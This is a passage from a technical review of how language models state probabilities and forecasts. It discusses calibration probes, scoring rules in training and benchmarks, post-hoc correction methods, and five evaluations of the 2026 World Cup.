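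Piskorz and colleagues studied full distributions by giving Llama-2-7B, a model without chatbot tuning, series of numbers to continue. They sampled 100 next values from the model for each series and trained a small network to predict seven quantiles of those draws from the model's internal activations. On artificial series, the predicted 90% ranges contained about 91% of the draws. On real data from sources the network had not been trained on, they contained 82%. These percentages refer to the model's own draws, not the true next values, so they would be just as good if the model were badly overconfident.

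The study compared single-number forecasts with the true values. The average of the model's 100 draws had a mean squared error of 0.0555, compared with 0.0668 for the number it produced by always choosing the most likely next token. Even a user who wanted only one number would therefore have got a better one by averaging the draws, at least under squared error, which favours the mean.

Some forecasting tests try to get a distribution from less information. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, collected 2,256 questions from Metaculus, including some about dates and quantities. Their test takes one answer and one confidence value C between 0 and 1, and turns them into a bell curve centred on the answer, with standard deviation

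σ = σ_max(1 − C) + σ_min C.

The test's designers choose σ_max and σ_min, so the width of the curve depends on their choice as well as on the model's answer. A bell curve is also symmetric, so it cannot represent a launch that might be two years late but at most two months early.

The confidence targets are questionable too. For a yes/no question, the test compares the model's confidence with a target calculated from P, the probability that human forecasters gave to the correct answer. The target is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(2P). If the human forecasters were certain and right, P is 1 and the target is only 73%. A model that was equally certain would score better by giving 73% than 100%. The published results are also of little use for judging current systems, because the models tested ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2.

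*WorldReasoner* (2026), another forecasting test, also records one answer and one confidence value. It calculates no Brier score for dates or quantities. For multiple-choice questions, it scores only the confidence in the chosen option, so a forecaster can improve its expected score by choosing an option it considers unlikely. If it gives three options honest probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, choosing the first gives an expected score of 0.25, while choosing the last gives 0.16, and lower is better. The test also measures accuracy, which would penalize this strategy, but requiring a probability for every option would remove the incentive.

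### Whether stated probabilities are artefacts

A model asked for a probability may write "70%" because the number is common and sounds safe, rather than because it reflects a real estimate, and there is evidence for several such distortions. Point predictions come from the same models and are exposed to some of the same influences, but with a probability an evaluator can at least measure the error and correct it.

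Models favour round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports that Xiong and colleagues (2024) found stated confidence to be mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of five. The rounding does little harm in most cases. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a model's report at most 2.5 points from its belief, which adds no more than about 0.0006 to its expected Brier score on a yes/no question. Rounding matters more for unlikely events. If a model rounds a 2% chance to 0% and the event happens, its log loss is infinite, and the same rounding would reduce most of the 48 World Cup teams' chances to zero.

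Anyone with access to token probabilities can recover some of the lost detail. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the probabilities of the digits in the stated confidence to calculate an expected value. Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and the second is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The expected value is 86 + 3.5, or 89.5%, even if the model writes "95%". This calculation ignores any dependence between the two digits, but in tests on one model it worked about as well as sampling the stated confidence repeatedly, without the extra runs.

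The concentration between 80% and 100% was a more serious problem than the rounding, because the models were often wrong. Xiong and colleagues found that asking for several guesses, each with a probability, reduced the calibration error. More recent forecasting evidence points to the opposite fault, hedging towards the middle. In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues gave models news and market prices, then compared the models' probabilities with the market's for events that later happened. The models usually gave lower probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout gave moderate probabilities even when the market's were close to 100%, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely.

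Looking only at events that happened exaggerates this pattern. Suppose a market gives 90% to half of all events and 10% to the other half, and is perfectly calibrated, while a model gives 50% to everything. Among the events that happen, the market's average probability is 82% and the model's is 50%. The model appears to hedge, but it is also perfectly calibrated, and its weakness is a lack of resolution. The distortion is small when the market is nearly certain that an event will happen, because almost all such events do, so Llama 4 Scout's hesitation in those cases is better evidence of hedging.

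Some caution may also come from the prompt. Schröder and colleagues, for example, included a warning against overstating certainty in theirs. Moderate hedging does limited harm. A forecaster that puts the probability at 95% but reports 85% adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score, and an evaluator who sees the same pattern over many past forecasts can correct for it.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to correct. When Kim and Kang had models rate answers, replacing an accepted variant of a correct answer with the standard form raised stated confidence by 11 points on average. Correct answers received only about 6 points more confidence than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs they received less. These were small models judging facts, but the results show that a stated probability can change with wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is true.

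An evaluator can check forecasts for the same weakness by asking how likely an event is to happen and then how likely it is not to. The two answers should add up to 100%. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses such opposites, along with rewordings and shifted thresholds, for questions from the forecasting test ForecastBench.

Picks also depend on wording. In Schröder and colleagues' experiment, reversing the order of the instructions changed the share of picked scorelines that were draws by 4 percentage points, but changed the average draw probability by only 0.2. On this evidence, the stated probabilities were more stable than the picks, though the average could hide larger changes in individual matches.

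## Evidence from inside models and from training

A model that gives 93% to answers that are right only 70% of the time may have no better estimate, or it may compute a better one and not report it. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look there for a better estimate. They can also change the probabilities the model states, by training it with a proper scoring rule or by correcting them afterwards.

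### A probe on a forecasting model

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis made by further training the open model Qwen3-8B to forecast. The model reads a question based on the news, usually with several retrieved articles, and reasons in writing. It then gives a short answer, such as the name of a stadium, and a probability that the answer is right. It was right about 37% of the time, but its average stated probability was near 50%. It was overconfident even though the prompt explained that its answer would be scored with a Brier-type rule.

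A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. To train one, the researchers had the forecaster answer each training question once, and another language model marked whether the answer matched the outcome. The probe takes the activations at one layer for all the text up to a chosen point, compresses them into a fixed number of values, and computes a weighted sum z of those values. It estimates the probability that the answer is right as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights to minimise log loss, so the probe scores best when its estimates match the true frequencies.

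The researchers tried all 36 layers, seven stopping points and three ways of compressing the activations. They settled on layer 21 at the end of the reasoning, with a method that records how features vary together across the text. They appear to have chosen this combination by its results on the test questions, which would slightly inflate the probe's measured performance. For two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, they used separate questions to make the choice.

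| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | Chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, stated | Same, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probe halved the forecaster's calibration error, and it kept a smaller advantage on questions from two news sources outside the training data (0.064 against 0.089, and 0.140 against 0.178). It improved the scale of the probabilities but ranked the forecaster's answers no better than the stated probabilities did, so a simple correction of the stated probabilities, fitted to the same labelled answers, might have done as well. Sarfati and colleagues did not test such a correction on forecasts. When they tested one on mathematics problems, with a model already trained for calibration, it gave a lower ECE than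 the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

The evidence of unreported information is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, because the probe also ranked its answers better. That advantage remained after the researchers removed cases in which the model had written a probability during its reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the ranking advantage was no longer significant after a similar check.

### What a probe can show about belief

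Sarfati and colleagues' results support the claim that the model's activations contain information related to whether its answer is right. Their conclusion that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report" goes beyond this evidence. The probe is trained on outcomes, so it can use anything that separates easy questions from hard ones, whether or not the model uses it to set its stated probability.

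One such clue was in the prompts, which included retrieved articles. The forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when an article mentioned the correct answer, but on only 26% to 33% when none did. A probe could therefore do well by detecting that the articles point clearly to one answer. Probes applied to the prompt alone, before any reasoning, ranked answers about as well as the final probe.

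The researchers also changed the evidence in 1,792 cases, by removing one article or inserting a false one. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of them. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the written reasoning showed no change, but the probe's estimate usually still moved in the same direction as the forecast. The probe therefore responds to evidence that the written reasoning omits. This doesn't show that the probe detects a separate and better belief, because the test measures agreement with the stated probability.

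One way to test whether the model uses the information is to change its activations and see how the output changes. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) did this with small models answering factual questions, altering the parts that inflate stated confidence. Replacing those parts' activity with its average cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.568 to 0.018 in one case, but only from 0.555 to 0.374 in another. Correcting the stated numbers with ordinary statistical methods did better in both cases, reducing ECE to 0.008 and 0.016.

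Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found larger gaps on factual questions. Across two models and four question sets, a probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence, and the probe was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But it mostly identified which questions the model could answer. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 65% of the time.

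They then trained a model to state the probe's estimate. They replaced each stated confidence in the model's own written answers with the probe's figure, and trained an earlier version of the same model on the edited answers. On question sets not used in training, the ECE of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.542 to 0.113. A model can therefore learn to report this kind of information in ordinary text, at least about facts. Whether the method works for forecasts is less certain, because a model may have stored the answer to a factual question but cannot have stored the outcome of a future event.

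Both companies behind the forecasting study have an interest in its success. Eternis makes the forecaster, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran the experiments with its own AI research system, guided by human feedback.

### Why rewards for right answers ignore confidence

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned higher rewards. A common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with scoring by accuracy, an answer's expected reward is then its probability of being right, whatever confidence the model states.

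Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. For stated confidence q, the expected reward becomes

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, the chance that its answer is right. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16.

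The Brier penalty alone would not work when the model chooses both the answer and the confidence. The model could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and receive no penalty, whereas an honest answer with 60% confidence would receive an average penalty of 0.24. Log loss has the same problem, even when combined with the reward for being right, because its penalties are unbounded. An honest answer with 50% confidence would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong would earn zero if given with 0% confidence. This problem does not arise when the question fixes the event and the model supplies only its probability, so *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) could use the Brier score as the whole reward for yes/no forecasts.

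Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
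| Right-or-wrong reward, confidence from a probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| Right-or-wrong reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The apparent improvement in calibration on HotpotQA with the right-or-wrong reward came from getting more answers right. The model's ECE and Brier score both equaled its error rate of 0.37, as they would if it gave every answer 100% confidence. On the other question sets, both measures again matched the error rate, at 0.46. The Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy and removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA. On the other question sets, ECE was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

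Asking a model to reason about its uncertainty improved calibration much less than training with the Brier penalty did. When the researchers told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty after answering and before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

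Tests that give credit only for right answers create a similar problem when a model can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that "I don't know" earns nothing on such a test, while a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

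"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 9 points at a threshold of 90% and 3 points at 75%. The paper lists the penalty at 75% as 2, which actually corresponds to a threshold of about 67%. This scoring gives the model a reason to admit uncertainty, but each reply still shows only whether its confidence was above or below the threshold.

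Kalai and colleagues also reprint a well-known early example, the calibration plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the model's token probabilities were well calibrated after it learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning. Learning to predict text minimises log loss, so a model that systematically gave likely continuations too much probability could lower its loss by giving them less. Reinforcement learning need not preserve this calibration. The plots cover probabilities for the answer letters A to D in a model now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about the forecasts that current models state.

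### Training on five proper scores

Many different proper scores can serve as the reward for forecasts of real events. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five proper scores. They used 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, gave the model only articles published before a cutoff date, and tested it on another 965 questions. For each training question, the model wrote eight forecasts, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

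All five rewards are highest on average when the model reports honest probabilities, but they differ in how strongly they separate forecasts that are wrong by different amounts. If an event happens and two of the eight forecasts gave it 2% and 10%, their log rewards differ by 1.61 and their Brier rewards by 0.15. For forecasts of 50% and 58%, the differences are 0.15 and 0.07. The log reward therefore puts much more of its training signal into unlikely events. The two "beta" rewards give more weight to particular decision thresholds, low ones for Beta(2,8) and ones near 50% for Beta(8,8). The spherical reward, like the Brier reward, varies more smoothly.

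| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | Chance that an event that happened ranks above one that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

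Every reward lowered the Brier score significantly. The Brier reward lowered it by 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.031. In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. Training with the Brier reward more than doubled the model's lead over that constant forecast.

The differences between the better rewards are much less certain. The main comparison used one model per reward, trained with a single random seed, and another run could turn out differently. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three seeds each, the order reversed, with average Brier scores of 0.1651 for the log reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward. The three models trained with the Brier reward ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the averages. The log reward still had the lower average ECE, 0.043 against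 0.066, although its worst run had a higher ECE than the Brier reward's best. Some of each ECE is also noise, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.03 with 965 questions spread evenly over ten bins.

The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from less bias (probabilities that were too high or too low overall), less random noise and more information about the outcomes. Reduced bias contributed the most under both the Brier and log rewards. The Brier reward added more information than the log reward but reduced noise less, and this difference held across the three seeds.

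Methods that don't require further training of the model might achieve part of the gain. Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from training with the Brier reward. The study does not test how much statistically correcting the untrained model's probabilities would have helped.

Three of the five researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. The company has a commercial interest in showing that training on such questions works. That interest matters more for the claimed gain over the untrained model than for the comparison between rewards, because the company has no obvious reason to favour one formula.

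### Correcting forecasts afterwards

Anyone with a model's past probabilities and their outcomes can correct its new forecasts without changing the model. Past picks allow much less correction. If 64% of them were right, an evaluator can attach 64% to each new pick, but every pick then has the same confidence.

The usual method for probabilities is Platt scaling. It converts a probability p to its log odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and calculates

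logit(corrected p) = a × logit(p) + b.

The evaluator chooses a and b to minimise log loss on past forecasts. A value of a below 1 pulls forecasts towards the middle, so a forecast of 93% becomes 78% when a = 0.5 and b = 0. A value above 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the forecasts stays the same as long as a is positive.

Platt scaling can correct much of the error that training corrects. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. The correction used outcomes from the same field as the test, which a forecaster facing a new kind of question would not have.

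The right correction also varies between systems. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a system that combines searches and several model runs, set *a* to √3, which turns 70% into 81%. Its forecasts would have scored best with a more extreme value, 2.27. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same √3 to a different set of model forecasts, which worsened the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154. Even one system can need opposite corrections for different questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the model was overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from the economic database DBnomics.

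A large drop in calibration error can also be nearly worthless. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling and a related method often cut a version of ECE from above 0.4 to below 0.03 by making the forecasts almost identical, which removed most of their resolution.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate correction, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. A small language model with about a billion parameters takes the question and another model's forecast and returns a distribution over the event's possible probabilities. This distribution is built from beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. Its mean is the corrected forecast, and its width shows the calibrator's uncertainty about that forecast.

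The calibrator can't learn how wide the distribution should be from outcomes alone. Log loss on the outcome depends only on the distribution's mean, so beta distributions with parameters (30, 20) and (3, 2), which both have a mean of 60%, get the same loss even though the second is much wider. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus. They had no individual forecasts for Polymarket, so they used the spread of prices over time, a rougher guide to disagreement.

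They trained it on 7,824 questions and tested it on 1,614 later ones. The results with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, show what each part of the system contributed:

| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | Chance that an event that happened ranks above one that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, as stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
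| With the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |
| Calibrator with no forecast from Claude | 0.140 | 0.060 | 0.650 |
| Average human forecast or market price | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |

Platt scaling accounts for about four fifths of the improvement in the Brier score. The elaborate calibrator was more useful on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that supplied no training data. It lowered the ECE of another model, Qwen3-32B, from 0.097 to 0.059, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.148. Training the forecaster itself can also leave it worse calibrated than the untrained version. An earlier Lightning Rod model, built from Qwen3-32B and trained on log loss, had an ECE of 0.159 on the Kalshi questions.

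### Measuring the model or the system

Without Claude's forecast, the calibrator scored 0.140, which was better than the 0.146 Claude scored alone. The corrected score of 0.125 therefore measures a system that includes Claude, a second language model, thousands of past outcomes and many people's forecasts. Claude still contributed substantially, because without it the calibrator was much worse at telling which events would happen.

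Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so a forecast corrected this way keeps the model's ranking and takes its scale from past outcomes. A probe is also a correction fitted to past outcomes, but it reads the activations instead of the stated probability. With either method, the corrected score is the right one for an organisation that will use the model and the correction together. It is weak evidence of how well calibrated the number is that a person sees when they ask a chatbot a question.

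An evaluator can isolate a language model's contribution by applying the same correction to a competitor that has no language model. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) made this comparison for a system that combines a language model with probabilities from an outside source. On 4,974 questions, the outside probabilities had a Brier score of 0.0757 after Platt scaling, and the combined system scored 0.0732, so the language model improved the score by about 0.0025.

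## Five evaluations of the 2026 World Cup

The 2026 World Cup was close to a natural experiment in how to ask for forecasts. Five research groups asked overlapping sets of language models to forecast the tournament, and each group requested the forecasts in a different form. Every study covered the same 104 matches, so if a model ranks first in one study and last in another, the cause must be the questions, the scoring, the model's version, chance variation in its replies or the way the researchers recorded the results. Several of these changed at once, so the comparison shows that rankings depend on the method but often can't show which part of the method mattered.

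| Study | What it asked | How it scored | Who came first | How firm the lead was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shianifar and Faiud | Ten assistants each filled in the whole tournament once, before it began | Points for results, group tables and teams reaching each round | GPT-5.5 Thinking, 744 points (next: 717) | One run per model, no intervals |
| *WorldCup Arena* | Six models each made seven picks before every match, plus some picks for the whole tournament | Points with fixed weights | Claude Opus 4.8, 897 points (next: 853) | First in 54% of resampled tournaments |
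| Ding and colleagues | Four chatbots gave three probabilities before every match and could place a virtual bet | Brier score, calibration error, betting return | Claude on Brier score, Gemini on calibration, Grok on betting | Brier lead of 0.0001 |
| Schröder and colleagues | Seven models gave probabilities and a score for every match under 12 combinations of search, prompt and timing | Mainly the Brier score | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.506 (next: 0.517) | No significant difference in 21 pairs |
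| *WorldCupArena* | Thirteen systems forecast results, scores, players, events, statistics and the whole tournament | A weighted composite | Claude Opus 4.7, 33.8 (next: its search version, 31.3) | No intervals |

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in the pick contest, *WorldCup Arena*, and in both studies that ranked models by their probabilities. The bracket contest and the composite used some other versions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The three families finished in these positions:

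| Measure | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bracket (10 entrants) | 6th | 1st, 2nd | 3rd |
| Picks, total points (6) | 1st | 3rd | 5th |
| Brier score, four chatbots | 1st | 3rd | 4th |
| Calibration error, same chatbots | 4th | 3rd | 1st |
| Betting return, same chatbots | 4th | 2nd | 3rd |
| Brier score, seven models | 6th | 2nd | 1st |
| Composite (13) | 1st, 2nd | 3rd, 5th | 9th, 10th, 12th |

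### The bracket contest

The bracket contest awarded points for predictions of group-stage results, final group tables and the teams reaching each knockout round. The ten entrants scored similarly on the first two parts combined, from 491 to 530 points. Their knockout points ranged from 0 to 242 and had a correlation of 0.986 with their final totals.

GPT-5.5 Thinking was sixth before knockout points were added. It was the only entrant to name Spain as champion. Its predictions for Spain earned 52 points, 32 for reaching each round up to the final and 20 for winning it. Without the 20-point bonus, it would have led GPT-5.5 by 7 points instead of 27. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the most group-stage results right but finished sixth.

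Perplexity Pro and Grok scored zero in the knockout part, and bad judgement can't explain that. Of the 48 teams, 32 reached the first knockout round, so any list of 32 different teams would include at least 16 of those and earn at least 32 points. The scoring program almost certainly found no usable bracket in the two replies. Perplexity Pro led all ten entrants before the knockout points were added, but finished ninth. The ranking therefore depends partly on whether an assistant returned a long answer in the right format, and Shianifar and Faiud acknowledge that their contest tests the whole workflow as well as football judgement.

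### The pick contest

In *WorldCup Arena*, Claude led GPT by 22 match points, with a 95% interval from −49 to 94. Claude finished first in 53.6% of 10,000 resamples of the matches, GPT in 20.6%, and one of the other four models in the rest.

A 54% chance of ranking first is weak evidence that the leading model is the best. Resampling treats the tournament that took place as the truth, so it favours whichever model happened to lead. If all six models were equally good, luck would still put one of them in front, and that model would typically finish first in about half of the resamples.

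*WorldCup Arena* also scored the same picks in five ways. Claude led on match points alone, in the first half of the tournament and on the full scorecard. Seed, a ByteDance model, led in the second half. When each match day counted equally, GPT led and Claude came fifth.

A sixth comparison, which leaves out the most heavily weighted question, is also close. That question, worth 4 points, asked which side would do better than the bookmaker's handicap, a head start in goals meant to make the two sides equally good bets. Claude got 61 right and GPT got 55, a difference of 24 points, which is more than Claude's overall lead. Without the question, GPT would lead 544 to 542. The six models averaged 54.5% on it, little better than a coin flip, even though it carried the most weight.

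### The composite

The similarly named *WorldCupArena* used a composite score that gave 40% of the weight to the result and score, 20% to players, 15% each to events and statistics, and 10% to the tournament as a whole. Claude Opus 4.7 without search had the highest composite score, while the version with search predicted results most accurately, at 70.7%.

That accuracy is hard to compare with the others. It must leave out some of the 104 matches, because 73 correct results out of 104 would be 70.2% and 74 would be 71.2%. BetVictor's favourites were right 68.3% of the time, the most common prediction in a group of football fans 69.7%, and favourites on the prediction market Polymarket 65.4%. *WorldCupArena* calls these comparisons descriptive because the sets of matches and the timing differ.

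The composite is also hard to check. An S-shaped function converts the raw total into the published figure. Claude's five published part scores have a weighted average of about 57, which the function would convert to about 81, but the published figure is 33.8.

The systems gave probabilities for each match, and the composite includes a Brier score calculated from them. However, *WorldCupArena* publishes no separate Brier score for the forecasts made before kickoff, so readers can compare the systems' picks but not their probabilities.

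### Three leaders in one study

Ding and colleagues show that which chatbot ranks first can depend on the measure, even for a single set of replies. Of the four chatbots, Claude had the best Brier score, Gemini had the smallest calibration error, and Grok made the most money.

Each chatbot could stake up to $100 of virtual money on each match at bookmakers' odds. Grok placed 104 bets and made 10.3% on the money it staked, while Claude placed 73 and lost 18.1%. Claude's probabilities were close to the market's, but it bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time, and those bets lost 24%. Betting returns therefore depend heavily on how a chatbot acts on small disagreements with the odds, even though those disagreements barely affect its Brier score.

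Betting returns are also very noisy. For 104 equal bets on favourites, with winning bets paying $1.70 per dollar staked, the return has a standard error of about 8 percentage points from luck alone, so Grok's 10.3% is not clearly above zero. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, a return of 10.0%, without any language model.

### Why Gemini came first and last

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score of the seven models that Schröder and colleagues tested, but the worst of the four chatbots that Ding and colleagues tested. Both studies covered the same tournament but obtained their forecasts differently. Ding and colleagues used the ordinary chatbot apps with search. Schröder and colleagues sent standard prompts through a programming interface about 24 hours before each match, and their main ranking averages forecasts made with and without search.

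Search alone does not explain the reversal. Gemini still ranked first, at 0.497, when Schröder and colleagues looked only at forecasts made with search, two hours before kickoff.

Gemini's last place among the chatbots comes entirely from the 32 knockout matches:

| | Brier score, 72 group matches | Brier score, 32 knockout matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.485 | 0.477 |
| Claude | 0.489 | 0.428 |
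| Grok | 0.491 | 0.425 |
| ChatGPT | 0.493 | 0.429 |
| Betting odds | 0.486 | 0.431 |

Gemini was narrowly the best of the five in the group stage. The market had the best score overall, but it led in neither phase according to the study's figures, although the text describes it as leading in both.

The two studies may also have recorded some results differently. Both scored the betting market on the same 104 matches. Ding and colleagues mostly used opening odds from one bookmaker and got a Brier score of 0.469, while Schröder and colleagues used the final odds from 15 to 25 bookmakers and got 0.498. That gap of 0.029 is larger than the range among the four chatbots. Final odds include later information, so they should not score much worse than opening odds.

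A likelier cause is extra time, the 30 minutes played when a knockout match is level after 90 minutes. Both studies report scoring the result after 90 minutes. According to PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026), Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final with a goal in the 106th minute, so the match was a draw for a forecast of the 90-minute result and a Spanish win for a bracket. Ding and colleagues write that level knockout matches go to a penalty shootout and do not mention extra time, so they may have counted wins in extra time as ordinary wins.

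The numbers fit this explanation. Suppose the odds gave a favourite 60%, the draw 25% and the other team 15%. Recording a win for the favourite instead of a draw improves the match's Brier score from 0.945 to 0.245. Four or five such changes would account for the gap of 0.029, and the favourites won five more matches in the first study than in the second (71 against 66). This is an inference. The two studies may have had different favourites in some close matches, so different odds could explain part of the gap.

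If the inference is right, the errors affect all four chatbots in much the same way, so Gemini could still be last after a correction. Claude might lose first place, because its lead over Grok totals about 0.01 over the whole tournament, and correcting a single match could easily reverse that. Turning five wins at odds of 1.70 into losses would also cut the profit from backing every favourite from $1,041 to about $190.

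### How picks made draws disappear

Draws are the clearest example of how the form of a question can create an apparent bias. The six models in *WorldCup Arena* picked far fewer draws than occurred, which the study presents as a conservatism shared by all six.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave probabilities in the other two studies. Adding up the probabilities of a draw over all the matches gives the number of draws that a forecaster expected:

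| | Draws in 104 matches |
|---|---|
| Picked by the six models | 8–14 |
| Expected by the four chatbots | 24–25 |
| Expected from the betting odds used with them | 24 |
| Expected by the seven models, on average | 26 |
| Observed, as counted by *WorldCup Arena* | 27 |
| Observed, as counted by Schröder and colleagues | 29 |

Using the lower count of draws, the picks fell short by 13 to 19 and the chatbots' probabilities by two or three. Using the higher count, the probabilities fell short by four or five. If each match had about a 23.5% chance of a draw, the total would have a standard deviation of about four, so neither shortfall in the probabilities is strong evidence of bias. Schröder and colleagues estimated the shortfall for their seven models at 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 12.5 points too low to 4.9 points too high.

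The two counts of observed draws should agree, because both studies report using the score after 90 minutes. At least one study must have recorded some matches wrongly or applied the rule differently.

The models and prompts also differed. Only three of the six models in the pick contest appear in the two probability studies. The pick contest supplied long files on both teams and a bookmaker's handicap, and required all seven picks to agree with one predicted score. A model that chose 2–1 had to pick a win, whatever chance it gave to a draw. Even so, the change from 8–14 draws to about 25 is much larger than any difference between models within a single study.

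The models may have picked too many draws for the pick contest's scoring. A draw is seldom the most likely of the three results, and always picking the handicap favourite, and so never a draw, scored slightly better than the models' average.

*WorldCup Arena* bases a similar claim about goals on the predicted scores, which added up to fewer than the tournament's 303 goals. Asking for single scores would produce that shortfall even if the underlying forecasts were good. If two teams average 1.5 and 1.1 goals, the most likely score in the simple goal model used earlier is 1–1, but the expected total is 2.6 goals. Over 104 such matches, a forecaster that always gave the most likely score would predict 208 goals while expecting about 270. Asking for the expected number of goals would avoid the problem.

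The same reasoning applies to the finding that 2–1 made up 28% of all predicted scores. Few scores are ever the most likely result of a match, so even a well-calibrated forecaster will repeat them. Only the models' probabilities for each score would show whether they overestimated the chance of 2–1.

None of this proves that the models predicted draws well. Their probabilities could add up to the right number of draws and still be too high for some matches and too low for others. Testing that would require checking whether matches with higher draw probabilities ended in draws more often, and 27 to 29 draws allow only a rough test. But the claim that the models share a large bias against draws rests on their picks, and their probabilities do not support it.

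### How closely the models agreed

The four chatbots made the same pick in 92% of matches and split on the other eight. In each of these, one chatbot disagreed with the other three, and in six it was Gemini. All eight matches were also close in the betting market, so a small difference in probability was enough to change the pick.

Combining such similar forecasts helps little. Averaging the seven models' probabilities, which had a mean correlation of 0.943, improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the average model's. In the pick contest, a majority vote among the six models was right 65.4% of the time, slightly less often than Claude alone.

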